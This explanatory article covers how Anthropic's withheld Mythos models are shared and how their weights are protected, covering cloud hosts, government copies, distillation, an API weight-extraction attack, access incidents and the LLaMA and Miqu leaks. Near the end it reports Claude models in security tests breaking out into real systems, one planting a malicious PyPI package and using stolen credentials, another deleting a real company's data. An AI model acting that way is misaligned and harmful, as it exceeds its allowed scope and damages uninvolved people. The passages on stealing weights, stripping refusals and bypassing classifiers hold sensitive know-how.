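# Protecting the weights of a withheld AI model when outside companies use it

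## What is a withheld model, and why do outside companies use it?

A withheld model is an AI model that its developer keeps from the general public because of its dangerous abilities but lets selected outsiders use. The main example is Claude Mythos, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good tool. Many more organizations have joined since. These partners send requests to the model and receive its answers without needing a copy of it. Anthropic therefore has to prevent both unauthorized use of the model and theft of the model itself, and someone could use it without permission even if no copy has been stolen.

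### Weights, inference and APIs

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in files. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After a great many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, including how to write and break software.

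Inference means running the finished model. A computer loads the weights onto specialized chips and turns the user's request into numbers. It then combines those numbers with the weights to score each possible next fragment of text, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights, enough suitable chips, and software that fits the model's design can run it.

Most customers never receive the model's weights. They use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends a request over the network to machines operated by the developer or a cloud company. Those machines run the model and return only the answer. Mythos partners work this way, and at launch they could reach the model through Anthropic's own API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

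A thief who copies the weights gets around this arrangement. The files work without the developer's permission, the thief can duplicate them, and the developer cannot switch a copy off. Many of the safeguards are also separate from the weights. Anthropic's main defence against misuse of its strongest public models is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect requests and can stop the main model from responding. According to Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards*, Anthropic describes this layer as a configuration that it applies at inference time, distinct from the weights. A thief would not run it. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and the weights do include the results of that training. But a thief can counter this by training the model further on examples of compliance, which takes far less computing than the original training.

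### How Mythos Preview came to be withheld

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Testing then showed that it could, without human help, find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic gave these abilities as its reason for restricting the model. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Anthropic was therefore free under its own rules to loosen the restriction later.

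Anthropic described the model's abilities in enough detail for outsiders to check some of its claims. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also lists a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Willison (2026) traced what appears to be the OpenBSD repair in the project's public records and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Willison also quotes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's next-best model, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Willison noted that calling a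 model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but still judged the caution warranted.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model that its developer at first withheld entirely from the public, and the concern then was a general one about what machine-written text might do.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving outside organizations access to Mythos Preview. It named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them were to use the model for defence,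 by scanning code for flaws and staging attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### How access widened

The number of organizations with access grew fourfold within two months. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Demand far exceeded supply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's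 kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying by organizations seeking access.

A week later Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5, which existing partners could adopt at less than half the price. In August it began offering indirect access. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, and security companies began building the model into their own tools. Customers of these tools receive a suggested patch or an alert but never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic chose this approach because, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it.

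The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to include Mythos models. Security teams could then apply through an online form, whereas Anthropic had previously added Mythos partners in batches. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists three tiers of access, the lowest of which is open to individuals, such as independent researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. A verified person with an ordinary paid subscription can use Mythos 5.1 and, since November, its successor, Mythos 5.2. Life scientists have a separate verification programme.

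"Withheld" covers several degrees of restriction. In April 2026, only about 50 organizations could use the model. By December, anyone could apply, but Anthropic decided whom to admit and how many safeguards to relax based on the applicant's tier. People whose security tools run on Mythos in the background may not think of themselves as its users.

### One set of weights, two products

The public can also use the model behind Mythos 5, under the name Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the same day it gave Mythos 5 to its partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations of one model, with "the same underlying model weights". They differ in their classifiers. When these detect a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5%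 of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The same holds for the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

This makes the weights harder to protect. Before June, only Anthropic's staff, some outside testers and a few dozen partners, later about 200, used Mythos Preview. The weights of Mythos 5 and its successors are also used to serve the public, through Anthropic's own applications and three large cloud platforms, so the company cannot keep them in a small facility for vetted users. Anyone who stole the weights from the machines that run Fable would also have Mythos. Besides the risk of its use in hacking, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

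### OpenAI's restricted models, and models that stay inside the lab

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant more willing to help with security work, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had proved their identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this emphasis on checking who the user is with Anthropic's tighter approach. The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic now verifies individuals, and on 5 November OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to a select group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*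 (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, up from High for the model before it.

OpenAI's cyber models also differ technically from the public models they start from, because OpenAI trains them further for security work, which changes their weights. In August test results reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model it was built from, responded to 1.5%. OpenAI also offers vetted defenders a version of Sol without the outer layer of cyber guardrails, and that version responded to 2%. The small gap between Sol's two figures suggests that most of its refusals come from its training. If so, a thief would have to retrain Sol before it was much use for attacks, but wouldn't have to retrain GPT-5.6-Cyber.

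Some withheld models are used only inside the company that trained them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which its staff use heavily for coding and generating data, and which the company has no plans to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* calls this a big jump. It is unclear whether Anthropic is withholding the model because it is dangerous, since the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not plan to release. Partners can't misuse Model 2 because they don't have it, but someone could still copy its weights from the machines that store them.

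### The case for sharing and the case against

A lab can avoid the risk from partners by keeping its model in-house, but Anthropic gives partners access so that defenders can repair their software before similar models become common. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Glasswing's initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. Anthropic's forecast has held up reasonably well so far, since GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, looks like a model of that class and arrived five months later.

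A discovered flaw stays open until someone fixes it, though, and Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The head start helps only with the flaws that defenders fix before it ends.

The case against sharing is that every partner adds employees, contractors, laptops and stored passwords that the lab does not manage, and an attacker needs only the weakest of these. A breach came almost immediately, in April, when a group got into Mythos Preview through the systems of one of Anthropic's outside vendors. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that such a quick leak was no surprise, even with so few partners. The intruders do not seem to have used the model for attacks. Anthropic (2026) also found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos among the misuse cases it published for December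 2025 to August 2026, which is mildly reassuring, although those cases include only what the company detected.

The two cases conflict more as the programme grows. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If it is right, the exposure will be much greater than it was with 50 partners.

### Losing control of use and losing the weights

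Most partners can, however, expose the model to misuse. Someone may steal a login or an API key, or an authorized employee may ask for something the terms forbid. The harm can be serious, and the lab cannot take back an attack method that the model has already written out. But every request runs on machines that the lab or its cloud company controls, where filters can block it and logs can record it, and the lab can cancel the account. A lab can also suspend a whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US export control directive. Anthropic later restored both models.

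Someone with enough access to a model can partly copy its abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. The lab has no control over the new model. Anthropic has classifiers on Fable that are meant to detect such attempts.

Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. They can run it on private hardware, where the lab can't filter or log its use or cancel an account. They can also remove the model's trained refusals or give copies to others. If the lab then suspended its service, only legitimate users would lose access.

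## What is the difference between using a model and holding its weights?

Nearly all of Anthropic's Mythos partners use the model without holding its weights. A few cloud companies do hold copies because they host the model, storing the weights and running them on their own machines so that others can send requests.

The table lists several arrangements between a plain API and a file that anyone can download, ordered by how much the lab gives up, from least to most.

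| Form of access | Who holds a copy | What someone could take | Can the lab revoke it? | Who can see usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API on the lab's own systems | The lab, on machines it owns or rents | Answers | Yes | The lab |
| Reduced-safeguard API | Same as above | Answers, including some that filters normally block | Yes | The lab |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The lab or its host, which also keeps the customer's altered version | Answers from the altered version | Yes | The lab or host |
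| Weights run by a cloud host | The lab and the host | Customers can take answers; a thief inside the host might take the weights | Customers' access, yes; the host's copy, only if the host cooperates | The host, and the lab if the two agree on it |
| Weights in a government's classified or disconnected network | The lab, and the government or its contractor | The weights, for a thief inside the network | No, though the lab can withhold new versions | The government or its contractor |
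| Weights on a customer's premises | The lab and the customer | The weights, unless special hardware protects them | Only if the customer cooperates | The customer |
| Download | Anyone | The weights | No | Only whoever runs the copy |

Revoking API access is simple, as Anthropic demonstrated in June 2026 when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

When a developer relaxes a model's safeguards for a customer, the weights stay where they are. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. But the model's answers are riskier with relaxed safeguards, because someone who stole a login from a team in the middle tier, Red Team Access, could get help developing exploits that an ordinary account would not provide.

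In fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, and the provider trains the model further on its own machines. The customer then sends requests to the altered version. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) explains how customers can copy such models between regions and share them between accounts, all inside Amazon's service. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that a model learned in training. Anthropic's documentation for Amazon's service doesn't list fine-tuning among the features it highlights or those it rules out, so it's unclear whether any partner can fine-tune Mythos.

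None of the access routes Anthropic lists for verified Mythos users puts a copy of the weights on the partner's premises. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, normally let the public download the weights, but nobody can recall them afterward.

### Where Claude's weights are

Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the documentation for Anthropic's ordinary customers is also useful evidence about who holds Mythos.

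The clearest case is Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in accounts that AWS owns and operates. AWS has one such account per developer in each region where Bedrock is available. The developer has no access to these accounts, to the logs or to customers' prompts. AWS doesn't mention weights here, but the software can't produce answers without them.

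Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines that run the model. It lists Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as available to verified customers, and notes that Bedrock serves Mythos 5.2 at a different network address. AWS therefore holds the weights of all three. It is unclear how many copies AWS has, because neither company's documentation gives the number of regions that store Mythos. Customers can call Claude from 27 AWS regions, but many of these may only forward requests to a region with spare capacity.

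AWS customers can also use a separate service with a similar name. *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that Anthropic operates itself, while AWS handles logins and billing. AWS treats it as a third-party product and leaves it out of its own security certifications. Anthropic runs the model on AWS infrastructure, though it may also use machines elsewhere for customers whose workspaces were created before 18 September 2026. So the weights can be inside an Amazon data centre even when Anthropic operates the service. The service's model list includes Fable 5.2 but no Mythos model, although Anthropic's verification programme offers the service's customers all three tiers, each of which includes Mythos. This discrepancy doesn't affect the point about the weights, because the service offers Fable 5.2.

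Google Cloud also has two versions of the service, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Google Cloud's *Use partner models* describes Claude as a managed API, which customers can use without setting up any machines. Google almost certainly has a copy of the weights, since it operates the service, but this is an inference. Neither document covers where Google stores the weights or which of its employees can read them.

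Microsoft, by contrast, sells access to Mythos apparently without holding a copy of the model's weights for that purpose. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, both of which Anthropic operates. One runs on Microsoft Azure and covers only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The other runs on what Anthropic calls "Anthropic infrastructure", and every Fable and Mythos model in Foundry uses it. Anthropic doesn't say there who owns the buildings and chips behind this infrastructure. Because Anthropic rents machines from AWS, some of it may also belong to other companies.

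Two of Glasswing's eleven launch partners, AWS and Google, host Mythos, so AWS holds its weights and Google almost certainly does too. The other nine appear only to send requests, as do the roughly 190 organizations that had joined by June. An intruder at JPMorganChase, one of the nine, could steal a login or a list of flaws that Mythos had found in the bank's software, but would find no weights there. Breaking into AWS or bribing one of its employees could be much worse, because AWS has the weights.

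A lab also gives up some control over use when a host operates the service. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that platforms must keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and that these records stay with AWS or Google when customers use those companies' own services. This complicates monitoring, and Anthropic allows reduced-safeguard access on Bedrock only under a new monitoring arrangement. The lab also depends on the host to retire a model. Anthropic can't enter the Bedrock accounts, so AWS would have to delete the copies itself, and AWS's public description includes no rule on when it must do so.

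### Copies in government networks

The best public evidence about government copies of AI models comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, where both sides had to explain what a lab can do to a model already running on someone else's systems.

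The Pentagon at first argued that Anthropic could interfere directly. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Part of this fear came from an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the incident raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

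In an April court filing, Anthropic denied having any visibility, technical control or "kill switch" after the Pentagon deploys a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In May its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in court that Anthropic could not alter its tools without the military's permission, Bloomberg Government reported.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) describes how Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to the Pentagon. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor, and its part in the deployment ends there. The model does not change on its own afterwards, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the deployed copy or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a small monitoring program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program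 can't block anything. Anthropic's two prohibitions were purely contractual, as it had no technical means of enforcing them. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. The Pentagon offered no evidence to the contrary.

By then the Pentagon had changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only updates. Government lawyers then wrote that the Pentagon's true concern was a "poisoned" new version, meaning one with hidden harmful behaviour, rather than real-time access. Lawfare describes a related fear that Anthropic might build in undisclosed guardrails reflecting its own moral views. The judge saw no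 reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic, noted that many IT suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and ruled the designation unlawful.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the kill-switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a later version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that the law requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deliberately deceptive acts, not a contractor's openly stated restrictions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic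 asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

The two courts were applying different laws, and their accounts of the technology are compatible. A lab has no control over a copy that already runs on a government's machines, but it has much influence over the next version. This account is convincing, partly because the Pentagon had a strong reason to produce evidence of a kill switch and didn't. It also means that if a spy copied Claude's files from a military network, Anthropic might never know unless the government told it. The stolen copy would never improve, but it would keep working as well as it did on the day of the theft, including against software that nobody had patched.

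The court record doesn't show who holds the weights. Anthropic may deliver a model to the Pentagon itself or to a contractor, and the judge's order does not name the organization whose machines store it. The record is even less clear about Mythos. The judge cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it, but they could have used an API or their own copies of the weights.

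### What a user can take away through an API

An API user leaves with the answers, which in the case of Mythos may include working exploits. Enough answers also make distillation possible. It usually works like this:

1. The copier writes a large number of prompts covering the abilities it wants, often with the help of another model.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. If the lab forbids this, the copier may spread the requests over many accounts.
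3. It discards bad answers. With code this is easy, because a computer can run each program and check whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student, finds the weak areas and collects more answers for them.

The fourth step is ordinary language-model training on the teacher's text. For a prompt x and an answer with fragments y₁, y₂, …, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student assigns to each fragment given everything before it. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The student would learn more from each answer if the copier could also see the probabilities of the fragments the teacher did not choose, which is one reason for labs to restrict that information.

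Distillation can work very well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large model R1. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by large-scale trial and error.

Copying a model from its answers has limits. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks the answers didn't cover. A copier therefore has to query the model on every task it wants to copy, and it needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run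 the model.

Mythos's hacking skills would also be hard to copy by collecting Fable's answers, because an older model usually responds when a public user asks Fable about hacking. A copier would do better with a verified partner's account. Fable's answers to ordinary programming questions might still help somewhat, since finding flaws draws on general coding ability.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models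 to train home-grown rivals...*. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because examining a finished model doesn't show how much of its ability came from another model's answers.

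Distillation produces a different model with different weights. Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an API could also leak some of the original model's weights. They recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in API fees.

Their method relied on the last step of a language model's calculation. By then the model has turned the text so far into a list of h numbers. It multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has a row for each fragment in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next fragment. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of fragments, while h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. Because each list of scores comes from h numbers, the lists can vary in only h independent directions, however many someone collects. The researchers gathered more than h lists and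 used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to count these directions, which gave them h. The same calculation gave them W, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely fragments, but it let users raise the score of any fragment. By pushing a few fragments at a time into the top five, the researchers could reconstruct the whole list of scores. They also found h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

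The attack can recover only a model's last layer, because the earlier layers involve steps that aren't simple matrix multiplications. A single layer can't be used to write an exploit. But the attack showed that a seemingly harmless API feature can reveal weights exactly, so a lab with a withheld model has good reason to return as little numerical detail as it can.

### Should outside auditors get more than an API?

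Withholding that detail limits outside safety auditors, who want to see more of a model than its answers. Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with only an API has to look for dangerous behaviour by trial and error. A long run of harmless answers may only mean that the auditor never tried a prompt that would trigger the behaviour.

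Casper and colleagues call for "white-box" access, which lets an auditor examine the weights and the calculations inside the model. The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to give a forbidden answer, look for internal signs of knowledge that the model doesn't express, and fine-tune the model to find abilities hidden by its refusals. They also want auditors to see documents about how the lab trained and tested the model. Those documents could contain trade secrets, but the lab can share them without sharing the weights.

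The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned model illustrates the problem. The Pentagon evaluates new Claude models by giving them realistic prompts and comparing their responses with those of earlier models and of people. A model that misbehaved only after a rare phrase could pass this evaluation. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal this behaviour, though no existing method can guarantee that it will.

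Giving an auditor a copy of the weights creates one more target for thieves, and probably an easier one than a large lab. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a risk and suggest ways to give auditors deeper access without handing over the files. One is an interface through which the auditor sends a test to the lab's machines and gets back only the results. If the test requires fine-tuning, the lab can make the altered copy itself and delete it afterwards. Another option is a secure room at the lab, where auditors work on computers with no outside connection and staff check what they take out. Contracts can add penalties for leaks.

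This kind of interface would need strict limits. Someone who can record enough of the numbers entering and leaving a layer may be able to calculate its weights, much as Carlini and colleagues did with the last layer. The lab could let auditors study these numbers on its own machines and take away only summaries, but the auditors would be less independent, because the lab would decide what they can export and could watch them work. It would help to agree before the audit which tests the lab must run and which results it may withhold. For a model as dangerous as Mythos, supervised access on those terms seems better than either an API alone or a copy in the auditor's office.

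## What has gone wrong so far when restricted models were shared?

Anthropic lost control over who could use Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. In most of the failures made public since then, as in that one, people misused a model whose weights stayed on the lab's or its host's machines. The clearest cases of leaked weights are from 2023 and 2024, when two other developers gave outsiders copies of their models and someone passed them on.

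### Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, they used bots to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

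To get in, the group needed both existing access to Anthropic's models and the online address of Mythos Preview. One member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, already had some access. The group guessed the address using information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train models. That information showed how Anthropic names its models' addresses.

The group got the model's answers, but there is no sign that it got the weights. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic had found no effect on its core systems.

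In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner of Contrast Security said he thought thousands of employees at the partner companies could probably reach the model, and that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. No public evidence supports the claim about China. The Discord group got in through a contractor that worked for Anthropic, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept it out.

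The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August, a periodic review of the dangers its models pose. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers write and grade training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key let them use models unrelated to their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

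The two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve a few people and a contractor's systems in April, and the two weeks in Anthropic's account match the time between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's article. They differ on the method, since Bloomberg described a guessed address and Anthropic described a flaw that exposed a key. Both could have been part of one method, because a program usually needs an address to send its requests to and a key to have them accepted. The accounts also differ on who was involved, since Bloomberg described a forum group that included one contractor, while Anthropic mentioned only contractors.

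Accounts also conflict, to a lesser extent, over when the access ended. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group could still use the model. But Anthropic knew of the report by 21 April, when it commented for Bloomberg's article. If this was the same event and Anthropic's 90-minute figure is right, the group had already lost access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote.

The 90 minutes shows that Anthropic could cut off unauthorized use quickly once it knew, but it found out only when an outsider told it, after about two weeks of regular use. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low. thezvi agreed, but considered distillation a much bigger worry. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that needs roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. A script could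 collect that many in two weeks, though a few people typing questions by hand would not.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The second failure affected far more people and lasted much longer. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside workers rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people used these platforms in that time and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just grade a fixed set of answers.

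The safeguards failed without a break-in. A setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the groups it worries about, and that before April 2026 such a group could probably have got someone hired.

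Both failures on the contractor platforms ended in the same month. The investigation of the API key may have revealed that the filters were missing, but that is a guess.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that users had sent to the unfiltered models, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which workers deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers, and 62 came from other use. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

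This is decent evidence that nobody on the platforms built a weapon with Claude's help. It is weaker evidence about the exercises, since a malicious worker assigned to one would have had an excuse to ask dangerous questions, and staff read only a small sample of those transcripts. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that undiscovered failures of this kind had become more likely. Its previous Risk Report, published in February, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

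### Two leaks of weights: LLaMA and Miqu

In two earlier cases, a developer gave a model's weights to outsiders it had approved and then lost control of them. Both models are weak by current standards, but the cases are still useful as examples of this failure.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one, but nobody has publicly identified the person.

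Meta could discover the leak without an investigation because the link was public. It sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the files, but the copies kept circulating, and within weeks programmers had the smaller models running on ordinary laptops. Meta kept sharing models with researchers, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. That response was workable for a company willing to make its models public, but it wouldn't help a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous.

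The second case involved the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The files carried a watermark and held an older Mistral model whose weights had been rounded to take up less memory.

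Mistral made no serious attempt to get the copies back. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader credit the company. A month later Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, and at first offered it only through its own API and Microsoft's cloud, so those customers had no files to leak.

The same is true of most Mythos partners, but an employee of a cloud host, or of any government contractor that stores Claude's weights, might be able to repeat the Miqu leak. The Miqu leaker apparently wasn't spying or stealing for money, so a host that screens its staff only for those motives could miss a similar person.

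### Tests that reached the open internet

In the next set of cases, authorized users behaved as agreed, but the models reached systems they were not supposed to. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. One outside partner, which Anthropic did not name in its account, had built all of the tests.

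Anthropic (2026) describes each test as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The instructions told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also failed to state which systems were fair targets. Four different models got out:

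- Mythos 5 put a booby-trapped package on PyPI, an online library from which programmers download ready-made Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
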